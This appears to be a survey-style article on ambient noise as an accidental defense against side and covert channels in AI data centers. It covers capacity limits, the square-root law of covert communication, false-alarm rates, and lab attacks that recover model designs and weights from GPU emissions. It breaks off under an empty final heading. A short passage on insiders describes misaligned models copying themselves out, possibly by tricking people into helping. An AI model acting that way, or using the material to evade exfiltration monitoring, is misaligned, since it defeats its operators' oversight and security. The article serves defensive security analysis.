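# Ambient Noise as an Unplanned Security Defense, and What Happens to It in Dedicated AI Clusters

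## What ambient noise protects, and what a dedicated AI cluster changes

Ambient noise, in computer security, is variation in a system's surroundings that nobody added for security, such as radio clutter from nearby electronics, other people's programs running on the same hardware, and ordinary network traffic. A working computer gives off faint traces of what it is computing, and the noise makes them harder for an attacker to pick out. Because nobody designed this protection, people who change the surroundings for other reasons can remove it without noticing. An AI company changes the surroundings a good deal when it moves its work from a shared data center to its own cluster.

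In a shared commercial cloud, a provider can split a single server among several customers, called tenants, who don't know one another. The server contains accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. One tenant may be running a shop's website while another tests some code for ten minutes and leaves. The hardware does many unrelated things at once, and the provider doesn't really know what most of them are for.

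In a dedicated AI cluster, the same server is one of thousands of near-identical machines, which may all work on the same training run for weeks. One organization uses the whole facility and monitors it as a unit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's survey of existing security rules, focuses on this kind of single-tenant, single-owner facility. Real facilities can fall between the two settings. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes AI data centers that serve many tenants and may split one accelerator among several of them.

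### Leaks, and what there is to steal

A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something about it. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, a security document from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail than a guess with the wrong one, so an observer who times enough guesses can work out the password character by character, even though the program never discloses it.

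Besides timing, NIST's definition of a *side channel* covers variation in power consumption and electromagnetic emanations. According to *Side-channel Attacks*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, the electromagnetic field around a working chip carries the same data-dependent signal as the current that feeds it.

A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that someone inside a system uses to send information out. NIST's *covert channel* definition requires two cooperating parties, whereas a program that leaks through a side channel is a victim and does not cooperate. In the textbook case of a covert channel, two programs share one processor. One knows a secret and sends it without passing a file or message, by varying how much processor time it uses. The other, which has no right to the secret, receives it by noticing how long it has to wait for its own turn.

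The most important secret in an AI cluster is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains that a thief would target the weights because they are the product of the entire cost of training. RAND cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who has the weights needs only knowledge of the model's architecture and modest computing power to use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The unauthorized transfer of such information out of a protected system is called exfiltration.

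Model weights are also far larger than encryption keys. RAND put the largest models of the time in the terabytes, and one terabyte is about thirty billion times the size of a 256-bit key, a common size. A leak far too slow to expose a model's weights could therefore still expose a key, including one that protects a model.

### Where the noise comes from

Electromagnetic clutter, the most physical of the three sources, is the overlap of the weak fields that every chip, power supply and cable in a machine room radiates. It makes it harder to infer what one chip is doing from the field around it, because the sensor also picks up nearby equipment.

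Shared hardware is noisy in a different sense. Programs on the same processor compete for the same parts, so an eavesdropper who measures one program's effects on those parts also measures the effects of all the others. Cloud providers limit this sharing. AWS gives most customers their own processor cores, though some still share portions of the last-level cache, a store of fast memory that serves many cores. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) measured background activity in that kind of cache on Google's Cloud Run service and on a quiet laboratory machine. A given portion of the cache was accessed 11.5 times per millisecond in the cloud and 0.29 times in the laboratory, a difference of about forty times. The noise defeated most attempts with existing eavesdropping methods, but not the new methods that the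 team then devised.

Heavy traffic can also hide activity. Someone watching a network from outside can see when data moves and how much, even if they cannot read the encrypted contents. On a busy link, a single message is one of millions, and the start or end of a particular job may not show at all.

The noise floor is a useful concept for all three sources. It is the level of normal variation below which nobody can distinguish a signal in a single observation. Engineers compare signal with noise using the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. An observer who can watch the same event many times has more information than one who sees it once. There is still a theoretical limit on how fast a leak can carry information through noise, and MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* bases its proposed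 defenses on that limit.

### Masking and cover

The noise discussed so far helps the defender through masking, which means it hides a leaked signal from an eavesdropper. But defenders also check power readings and traffic counts for signs that something is wrong, and the same noise makes those signs harder to see. When it hides an illicit transfer from the defenders, the effect is cover, which helps the thief.

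The heavy traffic on a shared cloud link stops outsiders from seeing when a job ends, but it also stops the provider's security staff from noticing when someone is copying out a customer's model. Tenants move large files in and out all day and don't have to explain why, so a terabyte going out may be a theft or a film studio's backup.

Which effect matters more depends largely on the size of the secret. Masking matters most for small secrets such as keys, which can escape through a faint leak. Weights are hard to move unnoticed without plenty of other traffic to hide them, so cover matters most there. This is at best a rule of thumb, because a stolen key can help an attacker reach the weights.

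Noise both helps and hurts the defense against covert channels, because it garbles the message before it reaches the receiver but also makes the message harder for a defender to notice. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a US government guide, cites a finding that other programs on a machine can cut a covert channel's capacity by up to about 75 percent. The guide nevertheless tells evaluators to ignore this benefit and calculate capacity as if only the sender and receiver were present. The reduction depends on the kind of system and how busy it is, so it can't be guaranteed.

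That is the lasting weakness of ambient noise as a defense, and the reason to distinguish it from engineered noise, which a defender adds and controls. Still, ambient noise can be steadier than expected. Zhao and colleagues repeated their measurements between 3 and 5 in the morning and found eavesdropping hardly any easier than during the day. They suspect that the provider packs its remaining work onto fewer machines at night, which keeps each one about as busy as before.

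### What consolidation changes

In a shared cloud, other tenants on the same processor add to the noise, but they may also be eavesdropping. Moving to a dedicated cluster removes both their noise and that risk. Cloud customers can already do this on a small scale by paying AWS for servers that no other customer uses.

The hardware in a dedicated cluster is uniform, so if one accelerator leaks in a certain way, thousands of others of the same design probably do too. Uniformity also makes a machine that behaves differently easier to spot than it would be among mixed hardware. It is hard to say how much these chips leak. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, judges that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and adds that secret designs make this difficult for independent researchers to check.

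Training synchronizes the work across a cluster. The accelerators repeatedly compute for a while and then exchange results, which Guo and Tomlinson say produces traffic in very short bursts across tens of thousands of chips. An outside observer may find this regular pattern easier to recognize than the mix of unrelated activity in a shared cloud. It is much less clear whether any one chip becomes easier to read, because neighboring chips make nearly the same noise at nearly the same moment. The operator can at least compare each new reading with the regular pattern.

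A cluster that only trains models needs far less connection to the outside than a public cloud, which has to connect all its tenants to the internet. In Guo and Tomlinson's reference design, traffic with the outside world passes through one part of the facility, and operators of high-security sites can cap the flow at its gateways. A cap on outgoing data is called an egress limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside, which would record cryptographic fingerprints of the data so that an auditor could later demand to check the originals. It is hard to imagine anyone doing this for a public cloud. Consolidation does not always reduce the number of outside connections, though. Guo and Tomlinson note that some companies now train one model across several distant sites, and every link between sites is another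 place where an attacker might listen.

Dedicated clusters also make telemetry more useful. Telemetry is the set of measurements a facility collects about itself, such as power draw, temperature, utilization and traffic. Servers in shared clouds produce these measurements too, but the operator of a dedicated cluster also knows what job the machines are supposed to be doing and can check whether the measurements fit it.

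Consolidation removes some noise and changes the character of the rest, but a dedicated cluster is still noisy. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and the traffic inside the facility is immense.

### Who counts as an insider

With the other tenants gone, more of the remaining danger comes from insiders. An insider here is a person with legitimate access, or an AI model running inside the system, that acts against the system's owner. Counting AI models as insiders is newer than counting people, but other work now does so too. Guo and Tomlinson write that the autonomy of AI agents makes them insiders as well. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defense against the most capable states, calls misaligned models that might try to copy themselves out "a distinct form of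 insider threat".

A human administrator and a model have different ways to leak secrets. Gligor's guide left out covert channels that only administrators could use, on the grounds that an administrator who wants to betray secrets has easier ways to do it. A model is closer to the main threat the guide addressed, an untrusted program that handles secrets as part of its normal work. It cannot carry a disk out of the door, so unless it persuades or tricks a person into helping, anything it sends has to travel through the cluster's own hardware and connections, which the telemetry measures.

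### Two expectations

A focus on masking suggests that consolidation will expose the system. Unrelated users' activity no longer drowns out faint leaks, every machine has the same weaknesses, and the facility holds something that would interest a foreign intelligence service. Operators also have little guidance on replacing the lost masking. The Foundation for American Innovation found that current data center standards rarely recommend adequate controls on emanations outside classified settings.

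Noise can also give attackers cover, so a quiet, well-measured system might be easier to guard. RAND made a version of this argument in 2024, observing that the size of frontier models makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes the idea much further and describes purpose-built facilities with strictly separated parts and one-way data links. RAND thinks these could be built with existing technology but would be too restrictive for general use. The benefit also applies more to weights than to know-how. In a separate study, RAND calls the algorithmic insights behind AI models harder to protect because they are spread so widely.

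This second expectation assumes that defenders can keep up with the data they monitor. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts this, and warns that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may not be feasible at the data rates of AI training. It also points out that long training runs save checkpoints, which are snapshots used to restart the run after a failure, and that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. In a cluster where hardware fails every day, large copies of the weights are routinely moved around.

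## What theory says noise can and cannot do

The theoretical limit behind MIRI's proposed defenses is the Shannon-Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a channel can reliably carry information through noise. In its simplest form it reads:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the channel's capacity in bits per second. B is its bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies it uses, in hertz, and it sets how many independent pulses a sender can fit into a second. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, expressed as a ratio of powers rather than in decibels. It determines how many pulse heights a receiver can tell apart, and the logarithm converts that number into bits. A channel with a bandwidth of 1 GHz can carry 2 gigabits per second if the signal is three times as powerful as the noise, and 1 gigabit per second if the two are equal.

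Adding noise reduces a channel's capacity only slightly when the signal is strong. If the signal is a million times as powerful as the noise, doubling the noise lowers capacity by about 5 percent. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, capacity is nearly proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, so doubling the noise roughly halves capacity. Capacity stays above zero in both cases.

MIRI calculates the SNR needed to limit a channel to a tolerable capacity in two examples. Limiting capacity to 1 percent of the bandwidth (10 megabits per second for a 1 GHz channel) requires an SNR of 2^0.01 − 1, or about −22 dB. The noise is then about 144 times as powerful as the signal. Each further drop of 10 dB reduces the ratio of signal to noise tenfold. Limiting a 1 GHz channel to 1 kilobit per second requires about −62 dB, with noise 1.4 million times as powerful as the signal.

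At 1 kilobit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in about a quarter of a second, while a terabyte of weights takes about 250 years.

The noise in these examples comes from jammers that the defender controls. The formula applies equally to ambient noise that the attacker cannot predict, but the capacity is higher for as long as the surroundings are quiet.

Capacity is also a better measure for covert channels than for side channels. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) explains that the two parties to a covert channel can encode their message to survive the noise, whereas the victim of a side channel encodes nothing. The paper argues that this does not mean capacity overstates what a side channel leaks, because capacity counts only messages that a receiver can reconstruct reliably, and an eavesdropper can succeed with less information. For example, someone who has narrowed a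 password down to a thousand candidates can try them all.

### Averaging

An eavesdropper can recover a signal weaker than the noise by observing it many times and averaging the observations. If the noise in different observations is independent, much of it cancels out in the average. The typical error of the average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one observation and n is the number of observations. If the noise becomes ten times as large, the eavesdropper needs a hundred times as many observations to get the same error.

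In 1996, Kocher applied this reasoning to computer security in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. In a timing attack on a cryptographic program, Kocher treated the differences caused by one part of the secret key as the signal, and everything else that affected the timing as noise. In the paper's example, an attacker needs 1,000 measurements when the timing varies by 10 milliseconds, and the defender then adds a random delay that varies by one second. This makes the noise a hundred times as large. The number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise, so it rises to about 10 million. Kocher thought this was more than most attackers could collect, but still too small a margin by the standards of cryptography.

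The Shannon-Hartley formula also implies that the minimum number of measurements grows with roughly the square of the noise amplitude when the signal is weak. A channel of bandwidth B allows 2B independent measurements per second, so each measurement can reveal at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) uses this quantity to bound an attacker's chance of success, which also gives a minimum number of measurements. At an SNR of 0.01, for example, each measurement reveals at most 0.007 bits, so recovering a 256-bit key takes at least 36,000 measurements. Noise of ten times the amplitude has a hundred times the power, which raises the minimum to about 3.5 million. The bound is loose, and a real attack may need far more measurements. According to the paper, the bound is useless for judging programs that use masking, a countermeasure that splits secrets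 into random parts.

Averaging takes time, which an attacker may not have. In Kocher's example, the added delay has to average several seconds to vary by a full second. At three or four seconds per operation, the 10 million measurements would take about a year. An eavesdropper also cannot average out the noise in an event that happens only once, such as the loading of a key at startup.

The secret also has to stay the same. Kocher notes that the timing attack does not work if the program chooses a new secret for every operation. The same reasoning suggests that averaging is less effective during AI training, because the weights change at every step and measurements from different steps are of slightly different numbers. Once the finished model is serving customers, its weights stay fixed, and an eavesdropper could in principle average measurements for as long as that version is in use.

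Systematic disturbance is harder for an eavesdropper to deal with, because it is the same in every observation and survives in the mean. Suppose that the noise in any two observations has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The error of the mean is then

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

and however large n becomes, it never falls below σ√ρ. With a correlation of only 0.01, no number of observations can bring the error below a tenth of its original size. An eavesdropper who can work out what the disturbance looks like can subtract it, though, and then go back to averaging what is left.

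### How the noise of many machines adds up

Correlation matters even more when the noise comes from thousands of machines at once. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so the total fluctuation grows only as the square root of the number of machines, but it grows in proportion to that number when all the machines fluctuate together.

Kocher's measurements include a small test of the square-root rule. On a 120 MHz Pentium computer, the time for a single multiplication had a standard deviation of 12.01 microseconds. The full cryptographic operation consisted of about 352 multiplications. If their times varied independently, the total should have a standard deviation of 12.01 × √352, or 225 microseconds. Kocher timed 5,000 operations and found a standard deviation of 235 microseconds. If all the multiplications had been slow or fast together, it would have been more than 4,200 microseconds.

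The same arithmetic applies to a cluster's power draw. Take 10,000 machines, each of which varies by 100 W:

| How the machines vary | Calculation | Variation in total power |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 100 W × √10,000 | 10 kW |
| With a correlation of 0.01 | 100 W × √(10,000 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.01)) | about 100 kW |
| In step | 100 W × 10,000 | 1 MW |

In the middle row, a correlation of 0.01 makes the total vary ten times as much as it would if the machines varied independently, even though a correlation that small would be hard to notice between any two machines. If each machine draws 1 kW on average, an assumption made for this example, the cluster draws 10 MW. Independent variation is then 0.1 percent of the total, or 10 kW, and synchronized variation is 10 percent, or 1 MW. Measured power swings in real facilities depend on the job and on the equipment between the chips and the meter.

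Suppose an eavesdropper can see only the total power and wants to detect a change of 100 W in one machine. If the machines vary independently, the eavesdropper needs about 10,000 observations to bring the error down to 100 W. Synchronized variation of 1 MW would raise that to 100 million, if the swings were random from one observation to the next. The swings in a training run are not very random, and an eavesdropper who learns the repeating cycle can subtract much of it.

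The synchronized swing can also reveal when a training run starts, pauses or ends. Synchronization can therefore mask a single chip's activity better but the whole job's activity worse.

The operator, who has the job schedule, can subtract more of the cycle than an outsider. Some verification proposals go further and have the defender generate the noise, so that only the defender can subtract it exactly.

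### The square-root law

Noise can also hide an illicit transfer from a defender, and the defender, like an eavesdropper, can use averaging to find the signal. The main theoretical result is the square-root law of covert communication, which limits how much someone can send without a watcher noticing that anything is being sent. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved it for radio-like channels in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. In their model, a normally silent sender tries to reach a receiver while a watcher listens. The receiver and the watcher both hear random noise, whose strength is constant and known to the watcher.

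The watcher can raise a false alarm, with probability α, or miss a real transmission, with probability β. A watcher who ignored the readings and tossed a coin would have α + β = 1. In the proof, a transmission counts as undetected if even the best possible test is hardly better than the coin, with α + β within a small chosen margin of 1.

Under this law, a sender with n opportunities to send can deliver a number of bits both reliably and undetected that grows only in proportion to √n. As n increases, a sender who tries to exceed this limit will either almost certainly be caught or fail to get the message through. The limit holds no matter how long a secret the sender and receiver share beforehand. Bash and colleagues also show that sending faster and repeating the message does not get around it.

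Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) give an intuitive explanation in *Hiding Information in Noise*. Over n readings, the total power of the noise grows in proportion to n, but its random departures from the expected total grow only in proportion to √n. Any power the sender adds must pass for one of these departures to go undetected. The power a sender can hide therefore grows more slowly than the number of readings, and the amount it can send undetected per reading shrinks toward zero.

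The watcher needs only a power meter. Averaging n independent readings gives the noise power with a typical error of √(2/n) of its true value, which is 1.4 percent after 10,000 readings and 0.14 percent after a million. A sender who steadily adds 1 percent to the power can't be distinguished from this error after 10,000 readings, but stands out by seven standard deviations after a million.

The limit is severe for large secrets. The factor in front of √n depends on the noise at the watcher and the receiver and on how much risk of detection the sender accepts. If that factor is one, a value chosen only for illustration, a 256-bit key takes about 65,000 opportunities. A terabyte of weights takes about 6 × 10²⁵, or about two billion years at a billion opportunities per second. A different factor would change these figures a great deal, but the gap between the key and the weights would remain.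 That gap is wider than it would be under a fixed limit on capacity, because the number of opportunities needed grows with the square of the message's length.

The factor also shows how much a watcher gains from knowing the surroundings. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, study a watcher who first subtracts all the public activity that can be tracked, using every available piece of information about its timing and form. The noise that matters is what remains after this, which they write as

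σ₀² = σ_W² + σ_e²

where σ_W² is the variance of the watcher's own receiver noise and σ_e² is the variance of the error left by imperfect subtraction. The amount that a sender can hide is proportional to σ₀². A watcher who can explain enough of the normal activity to cut the remaining variation to a tenth of its former size cuts its variance, and therefore the undetected amount, to a hundredth.

This suggests that a busy facility gives a thief cover only to the extent that the operator cannot account for its activity. A synchronized training run may cause large swings and still offer little cover if the operator can predict them. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the remaining noise follows a bell curve with a known variance, so their formula is not a forecast for a real cluster.

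### When the watcher does not know what is normal

The square-root law depends on the watcher knowing how strong the noise is when nobody is sending. Suppose instead that the normal level could be anywhere within 1 percent of the watcher's best estimate. Averaging about 20,000 readings still reduces the random error to 1 percent. Further readings help very little, because the watcher cannot tell whether a slightly high average comes from an intruder or a slightly high normal level.

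A sender who stays within that margin does not have to get quieter over time. The amount sent undetected can then grow in proportion to n instead of √n, so a transfer that lasts a hundred times as long can carry a hundred times as much, rather than ten times. Bash and colleagues attribute the difference to the watcher having no constant baseline for comparison. This remains one of the recognized exceptions to the law. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) explains that if the normal state is a mixture of several possible conditions, the readings during a transmission may match that mixture.

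How much a sender gains from this depends on what the watcher can learn about the noise. *Covert communications when the warden does not know the background noise power* (2016) considers a watcher who does not know the noise level at first but observes many separate periods, only some of which may contain a transmission. Such a watcher can often bring the limit back to √n. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a watcher can measure the noise accurately during quiet periods unless the noise level keeps changing at random, in which case earlier measurements do not give the current normal level.

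Some early results also exaggerated how much a sender could gain. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) criticizes earlier work for judging the watcher's performance at the noise level that makes detection hardest, which a sender cannot count on. The paper gets significantly different results when it accounts for how likely each noise level is.

For a data center, how steady the noise is may therefore matter more than how loud it is. A thief can be easier to detect in a loud facility with a stable, well-understood noise pattern than in a quieter one whose normal level drifts. The operator of a dedicated cluster can measure the normal level during known jobs, but each new training job, software change or hardware failure may shift it, and the operator then has to measure it again.

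The law also assumes that the sender is normally silent, which is rarely true at a data center's network connection. Bash and colleagues point out that the limit no longer applies once the watcher allows the sender to transmit ordinary messages. A server that legitimately sends data all day can replace that data with other data without adding any traffic. An egress limit still applies, because it caps the total whether or not anyone can tell the legitimate part from the rest.

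### Rare thefts and frequent false alarms

A monitor that separates theft from normal activity quite well can still be of little use if thefts are rare enough. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated this effect for a small computer network with a few dozen users. The network produces a million log records a day. There are two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records show signs of an attack.

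Suppose that the detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000. That still makes about ten false alarms a day, so about two-thirds of the alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, which may still sound low, there are about 1,000 false alarms a day and only about 2 percent of all alarms are real. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(I|A) = P(I) P(A|I) / [P(I) P(A|I) + P(not I) P(A|not I)]

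Here I means that a record belongs to an intrusion, and A means that the record sets off an alarm. P(I|A) is the probability that an alarm is real. P(I) is the base rate, the share of records that belong to intrusions, which is 0.00002 in the example. P(A|I) is the detection rate, and P(A|not I) is the false-alarm rate. The fallacy in the title is the common habit of judging an alarm by the detector's quality and forgetting the base rate.

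| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | about 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | about 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Missing almost a third of the suspicious records barely changes the result, while a tenfold rise in the false-alarm rate ruins it. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems, and expected security staff to start ignoring a detector that was usually wrong. That expectation is plausible, but Axelsson did not measure it.

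A large cluster has a much lower base rate than Axelsson's small network. Suppose 10,000 machines each report one power reading per second, or 864 million readings a day. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce 8,640 false alarms a day. If one theft a year disturbed 1,000 readings and the monitor caught all of them, about 0.03 percent of the year's alarms would be real.

Noise causes these false alarms, so the operator can reduce them by accepting lower sensitivity. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one reading in 100,000 exceeds the normal level by at least 4.3 standard deviations. Raising the threshold to 5.8 standard deviations cuts this to about one in 300 million, or three false alarms a day for the whole cluster, but it also gives a thief more room below the threshold.

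Averaging lets the operator detect smaller sustained changes with fewer false alarms. If the monitor averages each machine's readings in groups of 100 and applies the same threshold of 5.8 standard deviations to the averages, it makes a hundredth as many decisions and raises a false alarm about once a month. It can also detect sustained changes a tenth as large as before, because the averages vary a tenth as much. This works only if the noise in successive readings is independent, and averaging may hide a disturbance that lasts a second or two. Assuming a bell curve is also optimistic, because failing hardware, which is routine in large clusters, produces extreme readings far more often than a bell curve predicts.

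Analysts can also change how they respond to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem, that acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which let staff wait before acting on an alarm. Waiting may be reasonable when a theft takes weeks, as a slow transfer of weights would, but a key could be stolen before the second alarm.

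Axelsson assumed these figures for a small office network and called for measurements to replace them. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more records while the number of intrusions probably does not grow as fast. He noted that calculating how well a detector can do requires a statistical model of normal activity. For a dedicated cluster, that model would have to cover failures and restarts as well as smooth running.

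## Laboratory experiments on electromagnetic clutter around AI chips

The masking formulas are useful only with measured signal and noise levels. Nearly all published measurements of the electromagnetic fields around AI chips were made on one GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of accelerator) at a time, in an ordinary room. Most of the experiments used GPUs sold for desktop computers, not data centers.

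The experiments also differ in what they recovered. A neural network is a stack of layers, each performing one kind of calculation on the output of earlier layers. Its design, or architecture, is the number, types and sizes of the layers. Someone who steals the design without the weights still has to pay for training.

### Reading a design from a distance

Different kinds of neural network layer use a GPU's memory in different patterns, and the strength of the GPU's emissions rises and falls with its memory use. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) showed that this kind of pattern can reveal detailed network designs, but the sensor had to sit on the GPU's power cable. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) reported preliminary results from two meters away and through a drywall partition. The researchers identified layers largely by eye,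 could hardly tell the shortest ones apart, and could not recover any weights.

The most thorough test so far is *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They trained a system called ModelSpy to reconstruct neural network designs from a GPU's emissions, then tested it on 260 designs that were not in its training data, running on five types of consumer GPU. ModelSpy identified layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and their settings, such as size, with 94.0 percent accuracy. The recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

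The 97.6 percent is the share of moments in a recording that the program labeled with the right type of layer, so layers that run longer count for more. Xiao and colleagues also counted the layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the reconstructed sequence into the true one. The average error was 14 percent of the length of the sequence. It was below 5 percent for variants of AlexNet, a fairly simple image classifier, and about 20 percent for ResNet-101, a much deeper one.

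The reconstructions were still good enough to be useful. The team rebuilt four image classifiers and trained the copies on the same data as the originals, and the copies came within 1 percentage point of the originals' accuracy. ModelSpy does not recover weights, so a thief would also need the data and computing power to train a copy.

A stolen design is more immediately useful for fooling a model than for copying it. An attacker can make small changes to an image so that a classifier misreads it, and this works better if the attacker develops the changes on a similar network. In one of the team's tests, images prepared on ModelSpy's reconstructions fooled the original classifiers 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for images prepared on a combination of common designs.

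### Distance, walls and Wi-Fi

The team tested the effect of the surroundings on only one GPU model, with 100 networks in each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy for layers | Accuracy for layer settings |
|---|---|---|
| No wall or added interference | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Concrete wall in between | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
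| Sensor 5 m away | above 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Sensor 7 m away | 42.3% | not stated |

A concrete wall made little difference, but accuracy fell by about half between five and seven meters. In open space, signal power falls with the square of the distance, so a sensor at seven meters receives about half as much power as one at five. Reflections make this inexact indoors, but it suggests that doubling the noise would have spoiled the reconstruction at five meters. At one meter, where the signal is about 25 times as powerful as at five, it would take far more noise. Ambient noise seems to limit how far away an eavesdropper can work, but to offer much less protection against one who can get close.

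The study directly tested added ambient interference only with Wi-Fi. Every recording already contained interference from the computer's own processor, memory and power supply. For the Wi-Fi test, the team placed an access point near the computer while another device downloaded data through it at about 240 megabits per second. At one meter, the access point cut layer accuracy from 97.1 to 88.4 percent. At two meters, accuracy was 96.6 percent, and Xiao and colleagues credit their noise removal for the small loss.

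A single access point does not represent the clutter in a machine room well. It transmitted near the frequencies that the team was monitoring but not on them, and its signal does not resemble a GPU's leakage. In a dedicated cluster, much of the clutter comes from other accelerators of the same design, which emit on the same frequencies and in similar patterns. This clutter ought to be much harder to remove, but the team did not test that with even a second GPU.

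The protection also depends on the attacker's method. Xiao and colleagues tested an earlier method, by Maia and colleagues, on the same long-range recordings after removing noise from them. Its average error in the sequence of layers was 49 percent, compared with 14 percent for ModelSpy. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues developed new methods that overcame the noise of Google's shared caches. A finding that clutter defeats an attack may therefore not hold for long.

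Unfamiliar hardware and software reduced ModelSpy's accuracy more than Wi-Fi did. When the team trained it on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, layer accuracy averaged 70.5 percent. Between different GPU models of the same generation, the averages were about 86 and 92 percent. When the team trained it on one software library and tested it on another, accuracy fell to 67 or 83 percent, depending on which library it was trained on. A version trained on both libraries lost very little accuracy.

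A mixed collection of machines therefore has some accidental protection, unrelated to noise, that a uniform cluster lacks. An AI company that writes much of its own software may keep some of this protection, at least while the software stays secret.

### Weights, one at a time

A network's weights are much harder to recover than its design. *BarraCUDA*, an earlier attack described in the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), extracted weights from an NVIDIA GPU's emissions. *Kraken*, released by Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues in March 2026, improved on that attack. In most of their work, the sensor was right next to a small embedded GPU running a two-layer network. They then measured emissions from a high-end consumer GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a small public language model with about a billion weights, from 25 centimeters away and from one meter away through glass.

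The researchers first found that the electromagnetic field depends on the weights. When they changed a single weight, a statistical test on 300,000 recordings detected a difference. This shows that information leaks, but not that anyone can work out the weight from it.

For the second step, they assumed they already knew seven neighboring weights and tried to find the eighth. This left 5,106 plausible values. They made two million recordings at one meter, averaging 500 for each of 4,000 inputs. The correct value then ranked near the top of the candidates. They did this for one weight in each of three parts of the model. At 25 centimeters and without the glass, half as many recordings gave better results.

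Picking one value out of 5,106 gives about 12 bits of information. ModelSpy recovered most of a network's design from a fraction of a second of emissions, whereas two million recordings in this experiment narrowed down a single weight, with seven others already known. The gap is enormous, but the ratio means little because the two experiments used different equipment and different GPUs.

Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker without the seven known weights could have to search up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) possibilities to find one weight, and would have to start again for every weight. The estimate assumes that the attacker can hold part of the calculation constant. This is difficult with a language model, because it turns text into fixed lists of numbers before the first layer, so an attacker who controls the text cannot freely choose the numbers. The researchers call the computing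 needed to recover every weight the main obstacle to stealing a full model, and describe exploiting the leakage from a distance as "not yet practical".

They also argue against dismissing it, because many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights, and a thief who has the public model needs to steal only those. That leaves much less to steal, but it doesn't help someone who wants a frontier model that a company has kept entirely private.

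The laboratory conditions also favored the eavesdropper because the researchers knew what the model was processing, and in some tests the GPU worked on as many as 128 copies of the same input at once. A commercial service usually handles different customers' requests together, and an outsider would not know most of them.

Some secrets are much easier to extract than weights. Anyone with the recordings made by Horvath and colleagues can count the tokens, or pieces of words, that the model generated. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports recovering the generated text from the emissions of a small device that runs a language model locally, and describes this as the first known demonstration. Neither result brings a thief closer to the weights, but a customer with confidential prompts may care more about the text.

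### Parallel computation as noise

A GPU produces noise itself. It runs its calculations in groups of 32 parallel threads, with many groups running at the same time. A sensor picks up the sum of their activity, so for an eavesdropper targeting one thread, all the others are noise. Horvath and colleagues point out that the specialized units modern GPUs use for AI calculations do even more work in parallel, which makes each calculation harder to pick out. Chip designers built in this parallelism for speed, so the noise it creates counts as ambient under the definition used here.

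However, parallel activity hides a secret well only if it is unrelated to that secret, and in AI calculations the threads in a group typically work on the same weights or the same inputs. Horvath and colleagues therefore analyzed each group as a whole, so some of what had been noise became part of the signal. Their results were much better than those of earlier work that considered one thread at a time.

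This is a potential problem for a dedicated cluster, where thousands of accelerators may run copies of the same model and a chip's neighbors perform closely related calculations. Their activity may still hide a single chip very well, since each copy processes different data at slightly different moments, but no published experiment has settled whether it does.

Unrelated work on the same GPU provides more dependable masking. Liang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both suggest adding such work deliberately as noise, though Xiao and colleagues warn that it could slow the model considerably. A company that has lost the noise of other tenants by moving to its own cluster would be reluctant to use expensive computing time to replace it.

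### From one GPU to a room full of them

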